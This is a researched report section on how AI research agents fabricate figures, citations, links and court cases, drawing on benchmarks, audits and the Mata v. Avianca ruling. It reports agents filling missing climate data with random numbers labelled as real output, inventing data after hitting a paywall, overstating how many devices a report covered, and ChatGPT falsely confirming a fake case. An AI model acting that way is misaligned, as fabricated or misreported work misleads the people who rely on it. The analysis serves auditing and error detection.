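Checking claims against the pages they cite requires less judgement. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents write investment reports on 25 large US companies, following the structure used by one of two research firms, A or B. A language model extracted 20 to 30 claims from a typical report, and another compared each claim with the page it cited. The last column below excludes claims the researchers could not check.

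| Agent | Not in cited source (A / B) | Could not be checked (A / B) | Not in cited source, of those checked (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11.2% / 10.8% | 2.9% / 6.1% | 12% / 12% |
| Perplexity | 18.5% / 17.2% | 5.9% / 1.7% | 20% / 18% |
| Gemini | 17.3% / 11.7% | 13.1% / 43.3% | 20% / 21% |
| Grok | 34.1% / 45.7% | 12.7% / 13.7% | 39% / 53% |

Of Gemini's claims that the researchers could check, about one in five lacked support under either structure. The unsupported share of all its claims was lower with firm B's structure, at 11.7 percent, because far more of its links there were too general, changeable or inaccessible to check. An agent can therefore lower its share of unsupported claims by citing pages that nobody can verify.

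Sources supported numeric claims less often than descriptive ones in seven of the eight comparisons. With firm A's structure, for example, Grok's sources supported 50 percent of its numeric claims and 62 percent of its descriptive claims. About four-fifths of all claims were numeric.

The unsupported share, which Haque and colleagues call a hallucination rate, can include numbers that the agent did not make up. The agent may have read a number on one page and cited another, or calculated it from figures on several pages. Each case needs a different correction, and the finished report does not show which one applies.

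*DRACO* (2026), a test published by the search company Perplexity, covers a broader range of topics. Its 100 tasks are based on requests from Perplexity users who had been unhappy with the answers. For each task, experts wrote about 39 criteria, half of which are facts that a good answer should state. Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 67.9 percent for factual accuracy and 64.6 percent for citation quality. Gemini Deep Research scored 54.9 and 51.5 percent, and OpenAI's o3 agent scored 51.4 and 45.8 percent. Perplexity's agent and Gemini both scored close to 90 percent for presentation, so a report's presentation is a poor guide to its accuracy.

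An average task had 20.1 accuracy criteria that added points and only 0.4 that took points away, so a wrong figure usually lowered the score no more than a missing one. A score of 67.9 percent therefore does not mean that 32 percent of the statements were false. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's agent scored 70.5 percent overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 50.4 percent with GPT-5.2 and 75.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ranked first with all three, which makes the ranking more credible than the scores, although Perplexity chose the tasks.

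### Following errors through the log

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, compared agents' claims with everything in their logs, including claims in the notes that agents write between searches. Their test, DeepHalluBench, covers agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, Grok and Salesforce. The commercial products lack convenient logs, so the researchers reconstructed the plans, searches and notes from what each product displayed on its web page.

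They distinguish four kinds of failure. A grounding error is a claim that nothing in the log supports (fabrication) or that cites the wrong source (misattribution). In a noise-induced error, the agent overlooks relevant evidence it had already retrieved. In an intent error, the agent ignores a condition in the question or takes a step that departs from it. A propagation error is a planned step that builds on an earlier false or unsupported claim.

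| Agent | Fabricated claims | Wrong source cited | Conditions ignored | Steps built on an earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible | not visible |

"Fabrication" here means roughly what it does when people call a record fabricated, but it also covers true statements that an agent remembered from training. The rates are higher than a user should expect from ordinary questions, because the researchers chose 75 of the 100 tasks from the questions on which two other agents had made the most errors and designed the other 25 to have no answer.

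Small differences between the agents' fabrication rates mean little, because the checking software's own error rate is about as large as the rates it measured. The software was right on 95.2 percent of claims in one standard test and 87.3 percent in another, which used scientific claims. Two people also labeled about 8,800 items from 20 logs. Zhan and colleagues used these labels to improve the software, but do not report how well the improved version did on other logs.

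The researchers looked for the earliest error behind each failure on the 50 questions with short answers. For most agents, this was often an unsupported claim in the notes that the agent later treated as established. In logs with no such error, the commercial agents often made up an answer at the end, while Salesforce's agent declined to give one. An auditor therefore has to check the notes as well as the final write-up.

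Zhan and colleagues also describe a domino effect that starts early. They divided each log into three equal parts and found that, for Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57 percent of the errors that led to others were in the first part. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an early error has more later steps to affect. Suppose errors occur evenly through the log and each is equally likely to lead to any later one. The share of these source errors in the first third would then be:

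(1/3 − 1/18) / (1/2) = 5/9 ≈ 56 percent

A result just above 57 percent is close to chance. The small figures in the table's last column also suggest that few planned steps carried over an earlier error.

The finding about overlooked evidence matters more for compiled statistics. All six agents used pages from early searches more than later ones. The researchers also grouped similar passages and compared groups of about equal relevance. The agents had ignored 84 percent of the small groups and 74 percent of the large ones. A fact that appears on many pages is therefore more likely to reach the report than one that appears on a single page, as an obscure recall often does.

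The 25 questions without an answer tested whether agents could abstain. The researchers made each one by changing a detail in a solvable question, such as a date, so that no answer fit. Gemini did not recognize any of these questions as unanswerable, and OpenAI's agent recognized 28 percent. Salesforce's agent did best with 80 percent, but it also declined 80 percent of all 50 short-answer questions and got none of the solvable ones right. It was apparently no better than the others at telling solvable questions from unanswerable ones.

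### How fabricated records arise

Developers who can read an agent's code and logs are well placed to see how a fabricated record came about. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) list 28 incidents from four systems their group built to work with climate and other earth-science data. They chose the incidents to illustrate types of failure, and they warn readers not to infer rates from them.

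In one incident, agents could not download the output of a climate model. They filled the missing variables with random numbers and named them like real model output, so that any later step would treat them as data. In another, an agent tried several ways to access a cloud archive, reached a page that required payment, and continued with invented data. A plausible explanation is that the agents were copying programmers, who often test a program with placeholder values until the real data arrive. An agent that does this may never replace the placeholders.

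The same thing could happen in the recall example. Suppose an agent writes a script to open 60 recall pages and enter each cause in a table. Software caused 20 of the 60 recalls, or 33 percent. Five pages fail to load, including one about a software recall, and the script enters "Software design" for all five. The table then shows 24 software recalls, or 40 percent. It has no empty cells, and the count of 60 is correct.

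Agents also fill gaps with information remembered from training. In a literature review that Kuznetsov and colleagues examined, 7 of the 21 DOIs (identifiers for academic papers) had never appeared in any of the agent's search results. Some had formatting faults that the researchers recognized as typical of text recalled from training. In another case, an agent wrote that an inland city was about 392 kilometers from the nearest coast. Its data contained no distances, but the figure was roughly right. Remembered values are hard to notice because they are plausible, and they can be years out of date.

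The third route begins with a format in which every part must be filled. Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, using statistics from publication databases. According to the Oppo team, it planned 11 chapters, found that it could not access the databases, and filled the chapters with material it had generated itself. Other FINDER tasks required at least 30 peer-reviewed references, or interviews with five to eight industry experts, which an agent cannot conduct. Such requirements probably led to some of the invented content in the test.

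The evidence for this third route is weaker, because none of these studies gave agents the same task with and without the required format. The route is consistent with the unresearched answers that Bosse and colleagues got from some products when the prompt included an output format. Kuznetsov and colleagues began allowing "unavailable" as an entry after a system that had only monthly climate data drew conclusions about daily conditions because it was instructed to.

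These routes often combine. For example, a download fails, leaving a gap in the table, and the model fills it with a plausible value from memory. The experiments on tools that fail without an error message measured how often models invent figures when this happens, but on simpler tasks than these.

### Does training reward complete-looking answers?

A common explanation for all this is that training rewards answers that look complete. The scoring in *DRACO* shows how that could work. A criterion worth w points usually earns w if the agent states the right fact and nothing if the fact is wrong or missing. If the agent has a probability p of guessing right, a guess earns p × w points on average, and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore always pays. If a wrong figure cost c points, guessing would pay only when:

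p > c / (w + c)

With a reward of 10 points and a penalty of 10, an agent would gain by guessing only if it had a more than 50 percent chance of being right. With a penalty of 25, the chance would have to exceed 71 percent.

Agents that invent content can also get high ratings for overall quality. In the Oppo test, a language model rated the reports for coverage, depth, readability and how well they followed the instructions. Kimi K2 ranked second among all the agents, despite its 87 errors in 100 reports at the writing stage.

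But these scores come from public tests, and companies may train their models on something else. Some evidence also suggests that training isn't the main cause. Sethi and colleagues almost eliminated fabrication in Gemini 2.5 Flash by adding one instruction, so any habit the model had was easy to override. Salesforce's agent declined far too often, which would be odd if developers always ended up rewarding completeness. The random numbers may come from imitating programmers, and a model that has learned from millions of full tables might fill in an empty cell without being rewarded for it.

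One could test the reward explanation directly by training two copies of a model, penalizing wrong figures in only one, and comparing how often each fabricates when data are missing. None of these studies did that, so the explanation is plausible, particularly for guesses, but unproven. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* reports that OpenAI is experimenting with "confessions", separate notes that a model writes after its answer to admit anything it made up or was unsure about.

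### What a log can settle

Some errors are visible in a finished report. MiroFlow, one of the agents in the Oppo study, wrote that it had covered more than 25 tablet devices, but its specification tables listed only 14. A reader could discover this silent sampling by counting rows. The report can't show where a number came from, so the auditor needs to find where the number first appears in the log.

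| First appearance of the number | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| A web page, file or database result | The agent retrieved it |
| Output of the agent's code, with retrieved data as input | The agent calculated it |
| Output of the agent's code, with no retrieved data behind it | A stand-in value |
| The agent's notes or final report | Training memory or invention, unless it follows from retrieved figures |

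The auditor has to trace a reported number back through the code to data that came from outside the program. Finding the number in the log is not enough. The random climate values, for example, would probably appear in a log because the agent's own program produced them. Rounding and changes of unit can also hide a match, so a search for "1.2 million" should include figures such as 1,203,418.

Anyone with Kimi K2's log could settle whether the fund's 30.2 percent return was a fabricated record by searching for the figure in the pages the agent had opened. The distance of 392 kilometers would pass a check on a map, but the log shows that the agent had no source for it. A log can also clear an agent of suspected fabrication. If the agent had opened Obsidian's announcement, Gemini 2.5 Pro could have seen from the log that Bases was real.

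Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model had to detect flaws that researchers had planted in the methods of AI-run studies. When it saw only the finished paper, it was right 55 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance if half of the studies were flawed. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 82 percent of the time.

Logs can be incomplete or wrong. Grok's web page does not show how the agent plans its work, so two of Grok's cells in the DeepHalluBench table are empty. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' systems, the literature search crashed 28 times, and each time the log recorded that it had found no relevant documents. An auditor who trusted that entry would have concluded that the agent had searched properly and that no relevant literature existed.

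In another of their systems, an agent requested weather observations from all twelve months. The software instead supplied a previously saved file that covered the same variable, years and region, but only June to August. It reported a successful match without mentioning months. The agent then used the summer data as the baseline for comparing several climate models. Nothing the agent had read revealed the mistake, so an auditor would have had to check the dates in the data file to find it.

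## Reference audits from bibliometrics

An auditor without a log can still check an agent's records against an outside register. Researchers in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, have long done this with the reference lists of academic papers. A reference list is a small dataset in which each reference is a record with cells for the title, authors, journal and year, and often an identifier such as a DOI or an ID from PubMed, a US database of medical literature.

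### Matching a record to a register

The auditor looks up each reference's identifier and compares the registered title and authors with those in the reference. If they differ, or if there is no identifier, the auditor searches several databases for the title, because no single database lists everything. A person then checks any references that are still unresolved. The auditor reports what share of the bad references the check is likely to find (its coverage) and how often it flags a sound one (its false-alarm rate).

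The same procedure works for a table of infusion pump recalls, with the FDA's recall number as the identifier. If an agent makes up a number in the right format, that number may well belong to a real recall of another device. Checking only that the number exists would then miss the error, but comparing the product, manufacturer and date would reveal it.

Human checks can change an audit's result a great deal. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, began with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as invented. The other 434 were not all sound, since the researchers counted a reference only if they could verify that details were made up. A check of titles alone would have passed one of the 30, which had the title of a real paper and named the right conference, but all its authors were wrong and no paper in the proceedings starts on the page it gave.

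Software that automates the matching raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand.

| Tool | Bad references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

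Common causes of false flags were mistakes in reading PDF files and gaps in the databases. About half of RefChecker's flags were wrong, even though a third of the references it checked were bad. In a more typical list of 1,000 references with 10 bad ones, the same error rates would produce about 10 correct flags and 500 false ones. A flag from such a tool is therefore only a reason to check the reference.

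A match can be wrong too, because registers contain phantom records. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, uses software that reads web pages to create many of its records. In *Metadata mega mess in Google Scholar* (2010), the information scientist Péter Jacsó showed that this software had credited papers to authors who did not exist, such as "P Login", from the words "Please login" on a web page. Counts of papers by author based on these records therefore treated some menu options as authors.

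Invented references are now creating another kind of phantom work in Google Scholar. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them, and that match no real publication. An audit that accepts a Google Scholar listing as proof that a work exists will pass these references. The paper's own audit has this weakness, since it accepts a title that several papers have cited.

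### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published *Fabricated citations*, an audit of medical papers, as a letter to *The Lancet*. They took every paper in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles, from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the totals at each stage of the audit.

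| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers | 2,471,758 |
| References in those papers | 125,615,773 |
| References the team could verify | 97.1 million |
| References judged fabricated | 4,046 |
| Papers with at least one of these | 2,810 |

The team retrieved the record behind each reference's identifier and used software to score how similar the record's text was to the reference. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team used filters to remove likely false alarms from the mismatches, then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the work existed but had the wrong identifier.

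The system's precision was 91 percent, so roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged were probably fabricated. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed, and the number could be large. The audit excluded 28.5 million references, or 23 percent, because they had no usable identifier. Invented references are more likely than real ones to lack a working identifier, so this step probably removed many of the references the audit was meant to find. In a comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a reader describes a materials science article, from outside the audit, with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs did not work.

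The audit can't show who or what invented the references. Some probably came from authors who did not check an AI system's suggestions, and others from paper mills, which are companies that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. In one journal, the same two authors published 11 papers that contained 15 fabricated references in total. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods. The missing detail matters because the team used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles, and validated the approach on only 500 records.

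Retraction Watch's article also transposes two digits in the number of fabricated references, giving it as 4,406. An agent that copied this figure would pass a support check.

### Tenfold or twelvefold

News reports of the audit describe a twelvefold rise, but the best-known figures show a tenfold one. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026:

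2,828 / 277 ≈ 10.2

The twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, according to a caption in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). A paper with 18 fabricated references therefore counts 18 times. The rate was about 4 in 2023, 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. It rose about 13-fold by the end of 2025 and about 14-fold by early 2026, so "more than twelvefold" is accurate for both periods.

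Fabricated references rose faster than affected papers because affected papers came to contain more of them on average. In 2023, there were about 4 fabricated references and 3.5 affected papers per 10,000 papers, or 1.1 fabricated references per affected paper. In early 2026, there were 56.9 fabricated references and 36.1 affected papers per 10,000, or 1.6 per affected paper.

The audit's comparison by article type seems to switch back to counting papers. CIDRAP reports a "fabrication rate" of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 for other papers. Dividing all 4,046 references by the total number of papers gives 16.4 per 10,000, which could be the overall rate only if nearly every paper were a review. Dividing the 2,810 affected papers by the same total gives 11.4, which fits if about one paper in eight is a review. An agent that put 16.7 and 56.9 in the same column would mix two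 different quantities, even though sources call both a fabrication rate per 10,000 papers.

### A much higher estimate

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references, including those without identifiers, from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints and working papers. They estimate that PubMed Central papers from August 2025 alone contained 8,140 invented references, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years.

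They searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1 percent of the references. They then removed news articles and other entries that were not academic works, corrected titles that the software had misread, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, because of typing errors and obscure sources. The researchers therefore counted only unmatched references above that earlier rate as invented. For example, if 0.5 percent of references had been unmatched in 2022 and 0.8 percent in 2025, they would estimate that 0.3 percent of the 2025 references were invented.

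For PubMed Central, the estimate for August 2025 was 0.27 percent of references. The Lancet audit's rate for late 2025 works out at about 0.013 percent, since it verified an average of 39 references per paper:

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013 percent

The estimates differ by a factor of about 20. The references that the Lancet audit left out probably explain part of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues' subtraction works only if ordinary matching failures stayed constant, and they may have increased. A paper from August 2025 may cite work from that summer that databases had not yet added, whereas they have had years to add the works cited in a 2021 paper. The true rate is probably well above the Lancet figure, but these two audits can't establish by how much. Zhao and colleagues' method also can't identify which unmatched references are invented, so it doesn't help someone check a particular list.

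### Links to pages that may never have existed

Research agents usually cite web pages, which have no register like PubMed. The closest substitute is the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used it in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* to audit links in AI systems' answers. When a page did not load, they looked for an archived copy, which would show that the page had existed and later disappeared. They classified links that neither loaded nor had an archived copy as hallucinated, meaning that the pages probably never existed.

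They collected 53,090 links from answers to 100 research tasks and 168,021 from answers to questions written by experts in 32 fields. In the first set, between 3 and 13 percent of each system's links had no trace of ever existing. These are five of the ten systems:

| System | Links | Did not load | Did not load and had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
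| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The ten systems account for only 23,269 of the 53,090 links, so the evidence is smaller than the totals suggest. The rest apparently came from 13 systems that the researchers excluded. The researchers report that 8.2 percent of links in the larger set did not load, but they do not report how many of those had no archived copy.

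Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that only run a search before answering (10.7 percent versus 4.8 percent). But the first figure combines only two agents, and Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5 percent, did better than the average search-assisted model. The result therefore mainly reflects one Google product from 2025. That product invented links far more often than the same model with ordinary search, so something in its longer process probably caused the problem.

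### Is 3 to 13 percent a lower bound?

The archive test can overcount invented links, because it classifies a link as invented if the real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but argue that errors in the other direction are larger, and they describe their rates as conservative lower bounds.

The size of the error depends on how much of the web the archive covers. Suppose it had saved 70 percent of the real pages that later disappeared. For OpenAI's agent, 6.6 percent of links led to vanished pages with an archived copy, so the share leading to all vanished pages would be:

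6.6 percent / 0.70 ≈ 9.4 percent

The remaining 2.8 percent would be real pages that the test counted as invented, so only 0.7 of the agent's 3.5 percent would actually be invented. The same assumption would lower the rate for Gemini's agent from 13.3 to about 11 percent. The high figure is therefore fairly reliable, but most of the pages counted in the low figures could be real.

The test probably counted some online pages as dead, because the researchers treated a failed connection as a page that did not load. When they later opened a sample of links from the expert questions in a real browser, 34 of the 65 with connection errors led to working or merely blocked sites. The researchers also excluded links whose server refused access, and they give this as one reason their rates are too low. But this exclusion can have hidden very few invented links, since the browser check found that 99.7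 percent of those pages were not dead.

The test also makes errors in the direction that Rao and colleagues emphasize. A website may show its home page when asked for a page that never existed, and the test then counts the link as sound. Without an estimate of how often this happens, the rates are better read as approximate than as a minimum.

The result for four of OpenAI's search-assisted models also looks suspicious. Roughly 110 of their links did not load, and none of these had an archived copy, whereas about 15 to 65 percent of dead links from the other systems did, depending on the system. Rao and colleagues infer that the four models invented every dead link. But the addresses may instead have carried tracking tags, which are added to identify where a visitor came from. The archive may hold a page under its plain address but not under the tagged one.

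### A tool for checking links

Rao and colleagues also released urlhealth, an 83-line program that performs the same test. It classifies links as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. They gave it to three models answering 435 of the expert questions, so the models could check their links and replace bad ones before finishing.

After the check, the share of links that did not load fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A table in the same paper implies final shares of 2.4, 0.7 and 0.5 percent, which would still be large improvements. The table may include links that a model proposed and later dropped, but that would not explain why Claude's figure is lower there.

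The program could not classify 10 to 20 percent of the links, mostly because websites blocked it. In the browser check, 11 percent of such links were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to each model's rate. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, benefited less. It called the program but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds.

An agent can also easily pass the program's check by replacing a dead link with a live page on the same topic, whether or not the page contains the figure. The experiment did not measure this, so an auditor should check replacement links especially carefully.

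Newer systems seem to produce fewer broken links even without the program. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built research agents from 14 models. For the 11 commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, between 94 and 100 percent of each model's links worked. Only 1 of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. The study did not separate invented pages from vanished or blocked ones, so the failure rate is the maximum share of links that could have been invented and led nowhere. For GPT-5.4, that is about 0.05 percent.

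### Why the two audits' rates are not comparable

The Lancet audit found one fabricated reference in about 24,000, while the link audit classified between one link in 33 and one in 8 as invented. The second rate is hundreds or thousands of times higher, but it doesn't show that AI systems are that much less reliable than medical authors, because the links come from unedited AI answers and the medical papers are finished work. People wrote many of those papers without AI or corrected them before publication.

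The audits also define an invented source differently. The Lancet team searched four databases for the cited work and accepted it if it existed, even if its identifier was wrong. Rao and colleagues checked only the web address, so their audit could count a real report as invented because of one wrong letter in its link, and would accept a made-up report whose link led to a working home page.

The unit matters as well. "One in 277" refers to papers, and a long document has more chances to contain an error. OpenAI's agent gave about 41 links per answer. If 3.5 percent were invented and the errors were independent, the share of answers with at least one would be:

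1 − 0.965^41 ≈ 77 percent

The same agent could therefore have an error rate of 3.5 or 77 percent, depending on whether the auditor counts links or answers.

### A real source without the number

A reference audit can show that a source exists, but not that it contains the number attributed to it. Citing a real source for a number it doesn't contain is the more common error, and people make it too. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies that compared claims in medical papers with the works they cited. About 25 percent of the citations were inaccurate, and 12 percent had major errors, such as a source that did not support the claim. Their larger update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), lowered the estimates to about 17 and 8 percent. Far more references in medical papers therefore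 misrepresent a real source than cite an invented one.

AI systems show the same pattern. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the cited page supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims made by agents based on commercial models. For GPT-5.4, whose links almost never failed, the figure was 48 percent. These figures are probably too low, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to every preceding uncited sentence, including any the agent had not meant to attribute to that source. The language model judging the claims also counted uncertain cases as failures.

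Support fell as the agents searched more. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the supported share dropped from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models read too many pages and confused facts from different ones. Longer reports may also contain more sentences that the test assigned to the wrong citation. Searching less is not an obvious remedy, because a larger search budget produced more accurate tables in the WideSearch runs described earlier. An agent with a large budget may find more of the right figures but cite the wrong pages for them.

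A larger audit found a lower rate of unsupported claims. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) collected ten search-assisted models' answers to 11,200 questions from online forums and compared 761,495 citations with the cited pages. For 30.6 percent of the citations, the answer seriously distorted the page or made a claim that was not on it. The rate ranged from 12.3 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9 percent for the worst model.

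The differences between companies in this audit are less reliable than the overall result. Anthropic's and Google's systems return the exact passage for each citation. For the other three companies, the researchers took about two sentences around each citation mark, which could include text the source was not meant to support. The researchers could retrieve only 58 percent of the cited pages, and forums were the most likely to block them.

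These rates can't be fairly compared with those for human authors, because people checked the medical papers, whose citations were chosen by specialists, while a language model judged the web citations, often on everyday questions. But both kinds of study found many more unsupported claims than invented sources, so an auditor who checks only that every link works would miss most of the errors.

A number that is missing from its cited page may have come from another page the agent read, as with the investment reports described earlier. In an example from *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an agent wrote that a $1 billion investment in AI by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5 percent of its annual fee income. The percentage was not in the cited source but came from a LinkedIn post and a PwC article that the agent had read and not cited. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM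 Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that some claims in everyday use of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek also came from search results that the answer did not cite. In such cases the citation needs correcting, but the figure may be able to stay.

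## Court decisions and withdrawn reports

When a lawyer relies on an invented source, a judge often explains in writing what was false and how it was discovered. The best-known example is a US lawsuit in which Roberto Mata said a serving cart had struck his knee on an Avianca flight. The airline argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing several court decisions that supported his position, at least six of which did not exist.

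In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel describes how fake court decisions ended up in a legal filing. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT. He asked it to argue that the deadline for suing did not apply, then typed requests such as "show me more cases". He never had the full text of any decision ChatGPT gave him, only excerpts.

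Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and they listed seven. The court searched too, could not find several, and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies of nine decisions. They handed in excerpts of all but one.

The excerpts made the fabrication easier to prove. The docket number, page in a printed series of decisions and Lexis database number given for "Petersen v. Iran Air" each belonged to a different real case. The claim in "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" is first about the death of George Varghese and then about Anish Varghese, who was denied boarding on a flight. The decision also cites others that do not exist. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010.

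Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial legal databases. The reply was worthless as a check because it came from the same system that had invented the case and gave no evidence that anyone had looked the case up. Asking an assistant is more useful when it can search an independent archive. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions. The user can then open the decision instead of relying on the assistant's answer.

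Schwartz had already searched for the full text of "Varghese" and found nothing, which was better evidence than ChatGPT's reply, but he assumed that the case was unpublished or hard to access. He had also confirmed two of ChatGPT's other cases through his firm's research service. Someone who checks two rows of an agent's table and finds them correct could make the same mistake of trusting the rest.

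Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court had questioned them.

### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has collected cases like this since April 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is usually not enough, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and calls this a judgment call.

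The database divides the errors into four main types: fabricated cases, which do not exist; false quotes, which attribute words to a real case that does not contain them; misrepresented cases, which are real but do not support the point they are cited for; and outdated cases, which have been overturned. One filing can contain several types.

The number of errors in a single filing depends on what one counts. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists 10 fabricated cases, 1 false quote and 7 misrepresented cases, whereas the lawyers admitted to six fake decisions. The entry apparently also includes the errors inside "Varghese", which cited four more cases that did not exist. Both six and ten are correct, but a table that mixed the two counting methods would be inconsistent.

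The total is growing quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By 23 November 2026 there were 2,334, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It would be easy to misreport this as the number of lawyers whom courts have punished. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted these entries:

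| Entries on 12 October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All decisions | 2,184 |
| Decisions in the United States | 1,492 |
| US decisions involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Of those, marked as a professional sanction | 116 |
| Of those, with an amount of money to pay | 158 |

Most of the US entries concern people who represented themselves. The last two groups together contain at most 274 decisions, or fewer if they overlap. The amounts include orders to pay the other side's legal fees as well as fines. An agent that answered "1,492" when asked how many US lawyers had been punished would be substituting a proxy, and its figure would be several times too high.

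The database cannot give an error rate either. Calculating one would require the number of court filings prepared with AI, which nobody knows, and the number of those that contained invented material. The database covers only the errors that someone noticed and a judge wrote about. It would have at most 100 entries whether courts caught 100 of 1,000 filings containing a fake case or 100 of 200.

For the same reason, the recent decline in cases is hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin plausibly credits the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but cases can also take time to reach the database. The total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, which is more than the 117 cases reported for the fourth quarter. If Robert's quarters refer to the dates of the decisions,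 at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters, and the figures for recent quarters will keep rising. The number of cases could also fall because errors have become harder to notice.

Patterns within the database have a similar problem. Pfefferkorn analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* About 90 percent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. This does not prove that small firms make more errors per filing, because they make up much of the profession and Pfefferkorn had no count of their filings. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of the 34 cases that named a tool, but it is widely used. In Vaquill's larger sample, 466 of the 587 entries for US lawyers did not name a tool, and the database lists AI use only as "implied" in most of these.

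Pfefferkorn's work also gives a rough idea of how reliable the records are. She read the court orders behind 117 downloaded entries and removed three, two because they concerned people without a lawyer and one because it was a duplicate. An error rate of about 3 percent is low, but an agent that counted rows without opening the orders would have included all three.

Some entries also depend on Charlotin's own checks. In one Kansas case, the court did not establish whether the brief contained invented material, but Charlotin notes that his checking software found at least two instances. He offers demonstrations of that software to potential users. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) has a looser rule and includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total of 100 is not directly comparable with the number of British entries in Charlotin's database.

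### Error rates for legal research tools

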